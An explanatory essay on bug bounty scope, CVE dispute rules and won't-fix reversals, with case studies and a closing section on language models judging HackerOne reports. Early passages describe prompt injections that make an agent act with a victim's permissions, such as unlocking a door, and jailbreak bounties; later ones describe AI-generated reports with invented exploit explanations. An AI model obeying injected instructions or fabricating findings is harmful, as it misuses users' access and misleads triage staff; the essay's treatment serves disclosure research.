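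A summary can easily lose this distinction, as news coverage of the new programme shows. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed prompt injections among the exclusions. But heise's *Google* reported that hidden injections that alter a victim's account qualify, and OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gave the example of one that makes Google Home unlock a door. An agent that relied on the SecurityWeek article would reject findings that Google pays for.

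OpenAI and Google both decide which reports qualify largely by who is harmed. A user who makes a model produce rude text in their own session has not accessed anyone else's data, whereas an injection can use a victim's permissions to harm them. GitHub puts more responsibility on the victim. It may reward an injection against Copilot that exposes another repository's data or bypasses a required confirmation, but not one that only influences Copilot's output. It added in its May announcement that if users choose to give an AI tool untrusted content, the decision to trust it is generally theirs.

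That principle is harder to apply to agents because people often use them to read material they haven't checked. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a stranger's bug report has chosen the report but can't know what instructions it contains. OpenAI's rules would cover a reliable attack of this kind if it leaked the user's sensitive data. GitHub's two statements are less clear, but its list of exceptions suggests that it would accept a report of the attack if the agent bypassed an enforced control.

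Scope also varies with the buyer. 0din, a bounty programme for flaws in other companies' AI models, offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's guardrails. Its scope includes models from Anthropic and Amazon, so it may pay for a finding that is out of scope for Anthropic's main programme.

Some programmes pay for reports of harmful uses of features that work as designed. A 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google explains that it should often keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. Acceptance of a report by a programme like this, or rejection by another, doesn't establish whether the original behaviour was intended.

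### Review costs and GitHub's changes in 2026

A programme usually pays only for valid reports, but it has to review every report it allows people to submit. Suppose that one in 30 reports of a certain kind is valid, and that each takes two hours to check. The programme then spends 60 hours on review for each valid finding. If most of those findings are minor, it may sensibly exclude the whole category, even though it will occasionally miss a serious flaw. The exclusion reflects the average report, so it is weak evidence about any particular one.

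AI tools have made this problem worse by making reports easy to produce. In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*, Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, says a bias towards speculative findings is reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" in a triage queue, because people have to spend time dismissing each finding.

GitHub's response began in May 2026, when it started requiring a working proof of concept that demonstrates real impact and told researchers to check the output of any tool before submitting it. It still welcomes the use of AI. A report that claims a behaviour "could lead to" harm without demonstrating it is now incomplete. The proof requirement should remove many false claims, but it can also exclude a real flaw if the person who found it lacks the skill or permission to exploit it.

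In the May announcement, GitHub also described a model of "shared responsibility", in which it expects users to decide which repositories they trust and to review code before running it. If someone downloads a malicious repository and its scripts run, GitHub generally regards this as a consequence of the user's choice. It said many reports of such cases are well written and technically accurate but mistaken about where the security boundary lies. These are by-design findings, and a proof of concept would not make them eligible.

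GitHub also stopped paying cash for reports that lead to a small improvement in its code or documentation but don't demonstrate a significant security impact. It sends branded merchandise instead. Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. In both programmes, a report can lead to a change without counting as a significant vulnerability.

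The second stage, which GitHub (2026) announced in July, changed the payments. From 27 July, the public programme pays a fixed $250 for a low-severity finding, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. Critical findings previously earned from $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A permanent invite-only programme now pays $1,000 for low-severity findings and at least $30,000 for critical ones. Researchers can qualify for it with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

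Researchers without a sufficient record on HackerOne can submit up to four initial reports to the public programme while they establish one. This limit makes the reputation penalties more important, because a newcomer who reports several accurate but ineligible findings could lose the chance to report a serious flaw later. GitHub argues that four attempts are enough for a newcomer with a genuine finding.

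Other companies have restricted reports more directly. Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple limited the number of open reports in August 2026 after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue. Google went further with its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the programme stopped accepting vulnerabilities in the products themselves on 1 October because most of the growing number of automated submissions were invalid.

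Google had already tightened the rules in March. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes two kinds of poor report the company was receiving. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding errors that had little effect on security or were in code that could never run. Stricter requirements for proof can deal with both kinds, whereas the October pause also excludes valid reports of serious flaws.

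A researcher who reported a Go vulnerability on 30 September could still receive a reward under the old rules, but one who found it two days later could not submit it to that programme. Google suggests other routes, including its cloud bounty for some repositories and a programme that pays for security improvements. It has promised an update on the paused part in the first quarter of 2027.

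## How disputes over CVE records arise and are settled

A bounty programme's rejection applies only to that programme, but a CVE record is public, and other databases and scanners copy it. A vendor may therefore have to answer customers' questions about behaviour it doesn't consider a vulnerability. A researcher can also fail to get a record for a flaw that the vendor denies. The CVE Program handles both complaints as disputes.

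### From refusal to decision

Suppose a researcher publishes a blog post about a photo-sharing program. Anyone with the link to an album can open it without logging in, which the researcher considers a vulnerability. The vendor, which is a CNA, designed the links to work that way.

Under the August 2026 rules, the researcher must ask the vendor for an identifier before asking anyone else. The CVE Program calls this the vendor's right of first refusal. For a public flaw, the vendor counts as refusing if it says no, states in advance that it will not assign an identifier, or does not respond for 72 hours. The decision then passes to a Root. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. That CNA may be a "CNA of last resort", which covers cases that no other CNA handles.

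If the researcher had kept the flaw private, the next step would depend on why the vendor refused to assign an identifier. If the vendor denies that the behaviour is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. But if the vendor agrees that it is a vulnerability and just doesn't want to assign an identifier, a requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope can assign one without a dispute.

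The August revision also added a way for vendors to lose the right of first refusal. A CNA must let people request identifiers without terms that restrict assigning them and publishing records. A vendor that took requests only through a bounty programme with a strict secrecy clause would probably break this rule, and the researcher could then go to another CNA.

The time limits are unclear in places. In January 2026, the CVE Board (2026), which approves the rules, discussed a case in which people had misunderstood them. According to its minutes, the 72 hours for assignment should begin only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. In the August text, the Root's time limit instead begins when the Root learns of the refusal, before it has made its own determination. The text also sets no limit on how long a Root may take to conclude that there is no vulnerability.

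### Escalation and its outcomes

Anyone can dispute a determination, an assignment or the content of a record. CNAs should first try to settle the matter with the people involved. If that fails, a separate policy applies, and its original version, by the CVE Program (2022), set out these steps:

1. The objector sends the CNA a written rationale, with evidence such as a security policy or engineering findings.
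2. The CNA acknowledges it within three business days.
3. The CNA decides within five more business days, or explains that it needs longer. If the extension exceeds 15 business days, the objector can go to the Root.
4. An objector who disagrees with the decision can escalate to the Root and then to the top-level Root, which follow the same procedure.
5. The Council of Roots may take up the case and make a final decision. If it declines, the top-level Root's decision stands.

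The CVE Program replaced this version in July 2025, so the current deadlines may differ. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), many people had called the old process a "black box".

A dispute over a published record can end in three main ways. The CNA can reject the record and replace it with a notice explaining why. It can keep the record but tag it as disputed, also with an explanation. Or it can leave the record unchanged because it finds the objection invalid. The CNA may also correct a mistake in the text, which can satisfy an objector who did not want the record removed.

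The rules allow but don't require a CNA to reject a record after determining that no vulnerability exists. The 2022 policy provided the disputed tag for cases where a report conflicts with the vendor's account of the technology and nobody has enough information to prove either side right. The rules don't treat the tag as a milder form of rejection. Under the policy, a record could carry the tag from the start if people agreed there was a bug but not that it was a vulnerability, and a patch did not prove that a vulnerability existed.

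### Admissions count for more than denials

Under Rule 4.1.1, CNAs should accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists, but there is no equivalent rule for a supplier's denial. In the case the CVE Board discussed in January, a vendor CNA did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. Another CNA sided with the researcher, opened a dispute with MITRE, and eventually published a record itself.

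Giving a vendor's admission of a flaw more weight than its denial is a reasonable rule about evidence, because a vendor seldom gains from admitting a flaw that doesn't exist but can gain by denying a real one. But a denial may also come from the people who know best what the product was meant to do, and the rule gives their knowledge no special weight.

Rule 4.4.3 also favours assigning an identifier, since a CNA that is undecided should assign one. Before making an unusual judgement, a CNA should also consult others, such as other CNAs or people who know the flaw. In the photo-sharing example, the vendor has no doubts and would refuse, but a CNA that knew less about the product might be undecided and so have a reason to assign.

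When a CNA assigns a CVE in a doubtful case, other people have to do the resulting work. Daniel Stenberg estimates that curl's library has about thirty billion installations, so security teams around the world run checks and install updates for each CVE in it. That work is wasted if the issue could never harm anyone.

In practice, vendors' denials can matter more than these two rules suggest. For example, MITRE had VulnCheck withdraw its record about Ray's missing login partly because of the vendor's security model.

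### What the disputes are about

Elder and Williams studied these disagreements in 2019, starting with CVE records from 2018 that had been publicly marked as disputed or rejected by April 2019. They removed records that had too little information, were debated in a language other than English, or were rejected for administrative reasons such as duplication. They also merged records that belonged to the same argument. In one case, a vendor had answered ten consecutive records with the same statement that it could not reproduce the problem on any version of Windows.

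Two raters then read the debates independently, labelled the objections and grouped 75 labels into five themes. The most common theme was the conditions an attack requires, such as the access an attacker must already have. The next was who is responsible for preventing the harm. The other three, which Elder and Williams do not rank, were:

- whether someone had triaged the report wrongly;
- whether the behaviour was part of the intended functionality;
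- whether there was enough information to decide.

Intent probably matters in more debates than those classified under the intent theme. An argument about prerequisites often depends on which attackers the product was supposed to resist, and an argument about responsibility depends on what the maintainers had promised users. For example, the virtualenv dispute was about whether the maintainers had ever promised that the tool would provide any containment.

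The product's maintainers started 90 per cent of the debates. In every case, the maintainer was not the CNA for the product, so someone else had issued the record that the maintainer opposed. Elder and Williams estimate that products whose maintainers are not the CNA account for only about a third of the records in the National Vulnerability Database. They warn that other kinds of dispute may have different themes.

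Maintainers changed the code or planned to in 22 of the 53 debates where their plans were clear, and planned no code change in 23. In the other eight, they planned to change the documentation or treated the report as a feature request. So maintainers who deny that a report describes a vulnerability often improve the code anyway, as KeePass did.

The study's text is unfinished. It has the placeholder "XX" for the number of records labelled in the first round, an empty citation and no results section. It describes a way to measure how often the raters agreed but gives no figures, so a reader can't judge how reliable the themes are. The findings come from the introduction and are best taken as a rough guide to one year's disputes.

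### How often records are disputed or rejected

For runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, searched the history of the CVE catalogue on 7 January 2026. The counts for three years of identifiers were:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Still tagged as disputed | 126 | 105 | 120 |
| Published, disputed, then rejected | 17 | 82 | 18 |
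| Published, then rejected without a disputed tag | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected without ever being published | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |

Fewer than one record in 200 had a disputed tag in any of these years. Most rejections were of identifiers that a CNA had reserved but never published, often because of internal housekeeping. Of the 2025 records that were either still disputed or rejected after a dispute, 13 per cent had been rejected. The figure for 2024 was 44 per cent, so the chance that a disputed record will be rejected seems to vary a lot. These percentages leave out disputes that ended with the CNA removing the tag, and people may still challenge the newer records.

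The low counts don't prove that the remaining records are sound. Beardsley suggests that most may be basically fine, but also that disputing a record may be too much trouble for anyone who isn't very annoyed. The maintainer of the "ip" package asked for a disputed tag, but other maintainers may never notice a record or know that they can object.

In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024), Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers on fuzzing, which tests programs by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. They concluded that the search for vulnerabilities in real software had led researchers to request and receive CVEs of questionable quality. A CVE can make a paper or a job application look more impressive even if the bug never posed a threat.

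### VulDB and the untrusted configuration file

In October 2025, members of the oss-security mailing list questioned several records that VulDB had issued as a CNA. Three concerned dnsmasq, a small program that provides name lookup and other services on a network. The reported attacks required dnsmasq to read a malicious configuration file.

Solar Designer (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, compared bugs in how dnsmasq reads its configuration file to an administrator destroying a system with `rm`, the command that deletes files. Nobody would assign a CVE to `rm` for that. If a configuration file can already make a program do equally drastic things on purpose, a bug in reading the file creates no new risk. Art Manion, a CVE Board member, cited the rule that behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, but thought a record might be justified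 if an ordinary user could get dnsmasq to load such a file while it was running as root.

VulDB agreed about `rm` but not about dnsmasq. It argued that a company might let some staff change a few of dnsmasq's settings through a web page, and one of them could use the bug to run code that the page was meant to prevent. It also argued that other software may rely on dnsmasq's exit codes, so even a crash could affect security. More generally, it did not think configuration files should be trusted, since people download them, share them and ask language models to write them.

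The web-page argument is VulDB's best, because it involves an attacker who gains a forbidden ability. But it doesn't show that the flaw is in dnsmasq, because the page's designer chose to pass the staff's text to a program that may expect an administrator to write its configuration. VulDB's comparison with Word documents is weaker, because opening documents from strangers is a normal use of Word.

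Solar Designer accepted that a CNA would find this hard to judge without the maintainers' help, and admitted to having perhaps been "unnecessarily harsh". Manion asked VulDB to mark the dnsmasq records as disputed, but VulDB went further and rejected the records, according to a message from Manion quoted in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* (Johansson, 2025). VulDB says it adds a disputed tag to a CVE when an objection is reasonable and rejects the CVE only when it is "entirely wrong".

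Better communication might have prevented part of the argument. VulDB had tried to notify the vendors before publishing, and complained that for several years more than 99 per cent of its notifications had gone unanswered. Olle Johansson's project, Kamailio, a server for internet telephony, had received a notification about four other records. A core developer took it for spam because it was vague, did not name Kamailio and came from an unfamiliar server. Under the rules, a CNA should make a good-faith effort to reach the supplier, but the supplier may still not recognise the message as genuine.

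VulDB also defended its general standards. Its staff review every submission by hand and turn away about 31 per cent as invalid or duplicate. It had published 5,099 CVEs so far that year and had rejected only nine after publication for technical reasons, or about 0.18 per cent. VulDB compared this with a rejection rate of 14 per cent across all CNAs in the third quarter. The comparison is probably unfair to the other CNAs, because most rejected identifiers have never been published. runZero counted 103 published records from 2025 that CNAs as a whole had rejected, or about a quarter of one per cent. VulDB's rate also counts only errors that someone noticed and VulDB accepted. VulDB had more than 200,000 submissions waiting, so it could not give each one much time.

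The same discussion covered two VulDB records about GNU Bison, a tool for building parsers. Both were already tagged as disputed because someone had run the named version and could not reproduce the problem. If the reported behaviour doesn't occur, those reports are false, whereas the objection to the dnsmasq records was mainly about which inputs the program trusts. The tag doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, so a reader has to look at the explanation.

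### curl's hostname with a leading dot

In the opposite kind of dispute, a reporter wanted a CVE record and the curl project's maintainers refused to issue one. Stenberg describes it in *a CVE dispute* on daniel.haxx.se. When curl opens a secure connection, it checks that the server's certificate covers the name in the web address. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`, but with some encryption libraries curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, which is not a legal internet name because it begins with a dot.

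The curl maintainers fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it. After discussion, they decided it did not deserve a CVE, because it could be exploited only if someone used an address that DNS can't look up, their computer had another source for that address, such as a local file, and the server there had a matching certificate. The reporter disagreed and went to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026.

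The reporter's position has a serious argument behind it, although Stenberg's account doesn't give the reporter's own reasons. Certificate checks are meant to stop one server from posing as another, and this check gave the wrong answer. The CVE rules don't exclude flaws merely because the conditions they require are rare, and a small risk is usually expressed with a low severity score. Stenberg describes such issues as "lower than LOW" and believes the project does more good by not issuing CVEs for them.

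MITRE (2026) calls this kind of policy a "bug bar", under which a CNA assigns identifiers only to vulnerabilities above a certain level of risk. After a valid dispute, MITRE's CNA of last resort can assign an identifier within such a CNA's scope. If curl had argued only that the risk was too small, it might have lost the dispute.

But MITRE considered a determination that the bug was not a vulnerability because it "requires a local attacker with privileges present". This reasoning compares what the attacker can do before and after exploiting the bug, which gives curl a stronger case. Someone who controls name lookups on the machine and holds a valid certificate for `*.example.com` could already pose as `www.example.com`. The bug lets them also pose as one odd name that hardly anyone uses.

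MITRE asked for curl's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time Stenberg gave much the same explanation and linked to the same public discussion. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June, more than four months after its first message. Stenberg wrote sarcastically, "This seems like a great system". In January, the CVE Board had acknowledged that email threads between organisations make disputes slow and hard to track.

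### More CNAs, different disputes

curl became a CNA partly to avoid what Stenberg calls "bogus CVEs". When the dispute began, he wrote about it under the name bagder on a social network, and other developers replied with similar complaints. An OpenVPN developer described reporters who got CVEs from MITRE after the project had rejected their reports. One report concerned a user who had turned on a management interface, placed it on a public address and not ensured that it required a password. The current rule on changes made by authorised users would probably exclude this case.

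Stenberg concluded that the system encourages every project to become a CNA and "police their own backyards". A maintainer who is a CNA can refuse to create a record, and the researcher then has to start the dispute. Without CNA status, the maintainer often has to challenge a record that someone else has published, as in the debates that Elder and Williams studied. MITRE reports that disputes over published records are still more common than disputes over whether to create one.

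If a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) refuses to assign a CVE ID and nobody appeals, the CVE catalogue contains no record to tag as disputed, and so no trace of the disagreement. curl publishes the reports it rejects, which makes its decisions easy to examine, but the CVE rules don't require other vendors to do the same.

### Disputes without an end

Some disputed tags are permanent. Johansson quotes Pedro Sampaio of Red Hat, who complained that disputes often stay open indefinitely and that most people who use CVE records can't tell how to prioritise them. Sampaio proposed a lesser identifier for issues that deserve attention but not a full CVE. Johansson expected disagreement to continue anyway, partly because some vendors dispute records "just to protect their brand".

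The CVE Board (2025) discussed disputed records in October 2025 and asked a working group to list all the open ones. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make the final decisions. Others preferred to keep both views on the record so users could decide based on their own circumstances.

Whether a single verdict or a record of both arguments is more useful depends on the disagreement. A panel could settle whether a GNU Bison crash occurs by having someone run the program. It would have more trouble with Ray's missing login, which is dangerous on an exposed cluster but may be acceptable on an isolated one. An operator could learn more there from reading both arguments. The CVE Board has also discussed showing whether anyone has validated a report separately from whether it is disputed. Readers could then distinguish a confirmed behaviour that people interpret differently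 from a claim that nobody has managed to reproduce.

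## Won't-fix decisions that were later reversed

A vendor can correctly call a behaviour intended and later become wrong, even if the code stays the same. In the notation used earlier, a flaw matters if it gives an attacker a new ability (in A but not in B) that the policy forbids (in F). A new product can make an old feature more powerful, which adds to A, and people can come to expect more protection, which adds to F.

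When attackers start using a behaviour, none of the three sets has to change. The vendor learns only that harm is more likely than it had assumed, and it may still keep its classification, as happened with Ray's exploited job interface. A later reversal may also correct a reviewer's misreading of the original report.

### The rule on changes over time

Under rule 4.1.13 of the CVE Program, "sociotechnical and other changes over time" can create new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability. For example, advances in computing power can make an existing cryptographic algorithm insecure. The algorithm produces the same output as before, but attackers can now finish a calculation that used to be impractical.

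The other example is plain-text protocols, which send data without encryption. Eavesdroppers could always read this traffic, so A has not changed. F has grown because people no longer accept that strangers on the network can read what they send.

The rule uses "may", so a CNA can also decide that not enough has changed. The rule sets no threshold for how weak an algorithm must be. If a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE Program must consider updating its rules, but it must not apply the new rules retroactively to existing identifiers and records.

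Microsoft made a decision of this kind about Kerberos, a protocol that Windows networks use to confirm who is logging in. Windows could still encrypt some Kerberos tickets with RC4, an old and weak cipher. In January 2026, Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) described this as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-20833, because an attacker might obtain such a ticket and work out a service account's password offline. Microsoft introduced the protections in stages and waited until July to remove the mode that only audited the use of RC4, according to its *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026). A sudden ban could have locked out older software that had relied on RC4 legitimately for years.

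### Google API keys that began to open Gemini

An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to an online service. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. A key identified the project to bill, and Google instructed developers to paste it into their web pages, where any visitor could read it.

Leon writes in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that this advice became dangerous when Google launched its Gemini models. If someone enabled the Gemini API in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys started to work for Gemini too, and Google did not warn the owner. A stranger who copied a key from a map page could then read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges.

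Leon's employer, Truffle Security, sells tools that find leaked keys and passwords. Its dispute with Google went as follows:

- On 21 November 2025, Truffle Security reported the behaviour.
- On 25 November, Google answered that it was intended.
- By 1 December, Truffle Security had sent examples from Google's own websites.
- On 2 December, Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of exposed keys.
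- On 13 January 2026, Google classified it as a privilege escalation, a flaw that gives someone more access than they should have.
- On 19 June, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys.

Google had some grounds for its first answer. Owners could restrict a key to particular services, Google's console warned about unrestricted keys, and the customer had enabled Gemini. The CVE rule on changes by authorised users also gave Google some support.

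But the reviewer could also have compared Google's advice to publish the keys with what the keys could now access. Leon's argument depends on the order of events, because the key was harmless when the developer published it and gained access to private data later. Willison (2026) highlighted the same point in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. The person who enabled Gemini may never have heard of a colleague's three-year-old map key, so enabling it was hardly a decision to expose the project's files.

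According to Leon, Google reversed its decision because its own keys were affected. Truffle Security had found 2,863 vulnerable keys in an archive of public web pages from November 2025. One key it tested had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing on the page used AI, but the key worked for Gemini.

This added little to the technical description of the flaw, but it weakened the explanation that customers had been careless, since Google's engineers had made the same mistake. Google hasn't published its reasons for the reclassification, but in its later documentation, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces, it justifies the new restriction by referring to keys that "might be shared publicly or linked to other services".

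Google took much longer to fix the problem than to reverse its decision. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays complaints from developers who received huge bills in the meantime, including one for $82,000 after 48 hours. These are the developers' own accounts, but Google also gave "unauthorized usage and billing risks" as its reason for the June restriction. Google planned to stop accepting all standard keys for Gemini in September 2026 and replace them with "auth keys", which work only for Gemini by default. Developers would then need different keys to identify a project publicly and to access its private data.

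### The Windows shortcut file

A Windows shortcut can contain a command that runs when the user opens it, and the user can inspect that command in the file's Properties window. Attackers found they could hide the harmful part of the command by filling the visible part with blank characters. The flaw is now tracked as CVE-2025-9491.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a Trend Micro programme that reports flaws to vendors, told Microsoft about the Windows shortcut flaw on 20 September 2024. A week later, Microsoft replied that the case did not meet its bar for servicing. ZDI sent more information in November, but Microsoft confirmed its decision on 3 March 2025, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). ZDI published the advisory on 18 March. By then, Trend Micro had identified close to a thousand malicious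 shortcuts, from campaigns going back to 2017.

Microsoft's refusal did not mean that the display was intended. A spokesperson quoted by Information Security Buzz said the company would consider addressing it in a future feature release. This fits Microsoft's servicing criteria, under which Microsoft can leave a real problem for a later version of Windows. Microsoft also told SecurityWeek that users typically do not inspect a file's properties.

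At least one outside expert agreed with Microsoft at first. In *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491*, Kolšek (2025) writes that 0patch, a company that sells its own fixes for Windows, considered the report and decided not to write a fix. Kolšek believed a suspicious user could always scroll through the command and find the hidden part.

Kolšek changed position after noticing that a shortcut can hold a command of tens of thousands of characters, while the Properties window displayed only the first 260. Even a user who scrolled to the end would not see the rest. The dispute was now about whether users could trust what Windows displayed, rather than how carefully they looked. The window had always cut off long commands, and a reviewer could have discovered this by comparing a long command in a file with the text in the window. It is not public whether Microsoft's first reviewer made the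 same mistake as Kolšek.

At the end of October 2025, the security company Arctic Wolf reported that attackers were using such shortcuts against Hungarian and Belgian diplomats. Microsoft then wrote in its guidance that it "does not consider this a vulnerability", because the user has to open the file and Windows already warns that the format is untrusted.

Yet Microsoft had already changed the Properties window to display the whole command. According to a note from CISA in the CVE Program's *Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the change came in Windows 11 version 25H2 and in the October 2025 updates for two other versions. Kolšek first dated it to November, then corrected this to say that deployment had begun in June and may have been gradual. The change probably came before anyone had reported the attacks on diplomats, so those attacks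 probably did not force Microsoft to act. The publicity in March may have contributed, or Microsoft may have made the improvement it had said it would consider.

Microsoft therefore reversed its decision to leave the window unchanged, but kept its classification. Others still disagree about how serious the flaw was. ZDI scored it 7.0 out of 10, while CISA gave it 3.3 under a slightly newer version of the same scale.

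Kolšek doubted the new window would protect many people, because only the most cautious would look at it, and they probably wouldn't open such a file anyway. When a user opens a shortcut in Windows Explorer, 0patch's own fix shortens any command longer than 260 characters and displays an alert. This would have broken the malicious shortcuts Trend Micro found. It would also break legitimate shortcuts with long commands, although Kolšek argues that people rarely open those by hand.

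Despite the change, Microsoft again refused to classify new ways of disguising shortcuts as vulnerabilities when researchers described them in early 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Says New Windows LNK Spoofing Techniques Do Not Qualify*. It gave much the same reasons: the user has to open the file, and the techniques do not bypass a security boundary.

### Saved passwords in Microsoft Edge

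In May 2026, researcher Tom Jøran Sønstebyseter Rønning disclosed that Microsoft's Edge browser decrypted all saved passwords when it started and kept them readable in memory. Microsoft first called this "an expected feature of the application" and pointed out that an attacker would need an already compromised device. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft says Edge’s plaintext password behavior is “by design”* (2026) reported this response on 8 May.

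Ten days later, Malwarebytes' *Microsoft is changing Edge’s plaintext password behavior* (2026) reported that Microsoft would stop loading the passwords at startup as a "defence-in-depth" measure. The change was already in Edge's experimental version. In *Microsoft reverses course on Edge password handling*, Endicott noted with some puzzlement that Microsoft still maintained the old behaviour fell "within the expected threat model".

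Microsoft's two statements are compatible. The behaviour added little for an attacker who already had full use of the account, as in the KeePass dispute over exports. That defence is weaker when the attacker has only a copy of the computer's memory, and KeePass's developer acknowledged a flaw of that kind in 2023. A copy of Edge's memory might have exposed every saved password, including ones the user had not needed that day.

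Microsoft has not identified a new technical fact that changed its mind. The most persuasive public evidence was Rønning's comparison of Edge with other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code that Edge shares with Chrome. Chrome decrypts each password only when the user asks to see it. The comparison showed that a browser did not need to keep all the passwords readable, though not that Edge had broken a promise. Microsoft's first reviewer could have made the same comparison.

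### Google sign-in, where the refusal mostly stood

Google ended up close to its original position in a dispute over "Sign in with Google", although the case looks like another reversal. When a company closes, someone else can eventually buy its domain and create new accounts with the former employees' email addresses. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey describes buying one such domain and using Google's sign-in to get into old accounts on services such as Slack, Zoom and HR systems.

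Ayrey, who heads Truffle Security, estimated that more than 10 million accounts could be at risk. This is a rough guess based on about 100,000 available domains, assuming 10 employees per domain and 10 services per employee.

Ayrey reported the problem on 30 September 2024. Two days later, Google filed it under fraud and abuse and closed it as "Won't fix", a status that can mean several things. On 9 December, the ShmooCon security conference accepted Ayrey's talk about it. Google reopened the report on 19 December, paid $1,337 and, according to Ayrey, said it was working on a fix. The timing suggests that the coming publicity contributed to the reversal, but Google has not confirmed this.

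Google later told SecurityWeek that no fix was necessary (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*). When someone signs in, Google sends the service their email address, their company's domain and an identifier called "sub", which is supposed to be permanent and unique to the account. If someone buys a closed company's domain and recreates an old email address, the new account should have a different "sub", so a service that checks it would deny the buyer access to the old account. Google also advised companies to delete their data from outside services before closing.

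The first reviewer could have known that this safer method existed. Truffle Security had noted in an earlier article that Google's documentation warned developers not to identify users by email address.

Ayrey answered that the "sub" identifier does not work well enough in practice. An unnamed engineer at a large technology company had said that it changed in about 0.04 per cent of logins, which affected hundreds of that company's users in a week. A service that relied on "sub" alone would lock those people out. Google replied that it had no evidence of the identifier changing.

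Under the CVE rule on shared functionality, the flaw lies with the services if "sub" gives them a secure way to identify users, and with Google if they have no secure way. Some of the changes to "sub" could be correct behaviour, for example if an administrator deleted an employee's account and created a new one. On the public evidence, Google has the better case, because it offers a documented method and the objection relies on one figure from an anonymous source. Data on why the identifiers changed could overturn that judgement, but neither side has published any.

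### Why known reversals are a poor sample

Reversals are much easier to find than sound refusals. A researcher who has persuaded a large company to admit a mistake has a good story and often a business reason to tell it. Truffle Security, Trend Micro and 0patch, for example, all sell security products. If the company was right to refuse, the researcher usually has little reason to publish the exchange, and journalists have little reason to cover it.

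Suppose a vendor closes 1,000 bug reports as intended behaviour and is right about 980 of them. The people who filed the reports get 10 of the 20 mistakes reversed, and all 10 reach the news. Someone who collected the news stories would find only wrong decisions, and would miss the 980 correct ones and the 10 mistakes that nobody managed to reverse. The cases above can therefore help explain how a refusal goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

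Some refusals that stand become public, but usually because the reporter still disagrees. Zero Day Initiative (2025) published another Windows flaw that December, which could mislead users about whether a file is trustworthy, after Microsoft decided in September that it did not meet the bar for immediate servicing. Truffle Security publicised that code from a deleted GitHub fork, a user's own copy of a repository, stays accessible to others. It said GitHub knew about this and had designed the system that way, but argued, in a passage The Stack quotes, that the average user regards the separation between private and public repositories as a security boundary. Published refusals are also a selected group, since they tend to be the ones with a good argument against them.

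The accounts are also one-sided, because most of the dates in the Gemini and sign-in disputes come from the people who reported the flaws, and the vendors have not published their internal reasoning. Even a careful timeline can contain errors. ZDI's timeline has an entry dated 30 July 2025 about its plan to publish the shortcut advisory, more than four months after the advisory appeared.

To estimate fairly how often vendors wrongly refuse reports, researchers would need a random sample of refusals, chosen before anyone knew which would be challenged. Independent reviewers could then assess each refusal against the policy that applied at the time. They would have to count later changes separately, because a vendor could have been right in 2022 to refuse to treat a public map key as a secret, even though the same answer was wrong once the key gave access to Gemini.

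## How well language models separate flaws from accepted behaviour

To classify a vulnerability report, a language model has to work out whether the reported behaviour occurs and whether the system's owner objects to it. In the 2026 scans of curl, models were usually right about the behaviour but much less reliable about the owner's view. Tests that give a single score for both tasks can hide this difference.

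### Predicting decisions on HackerOne

Bounty platforms record many more vendors' decisions than news stories about reversals do. Zheng and colleagues used 9,942 disclosed reports from 316 HackerOne programmes, which had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. They set aside a random fifth for testing, and told GPT-5 and DeepSeek to act as expert reviewers and answer only "valid" or "invalid". The models received the text of each report, but no policy, past decisions or running software. For comparison, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the rest of the reports.

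| Model | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% | 27.5% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek | 84.6% | 43.9% | 78.9% |
| RoBERTa, after training | 95.6% | 42.5% | 88.1% |

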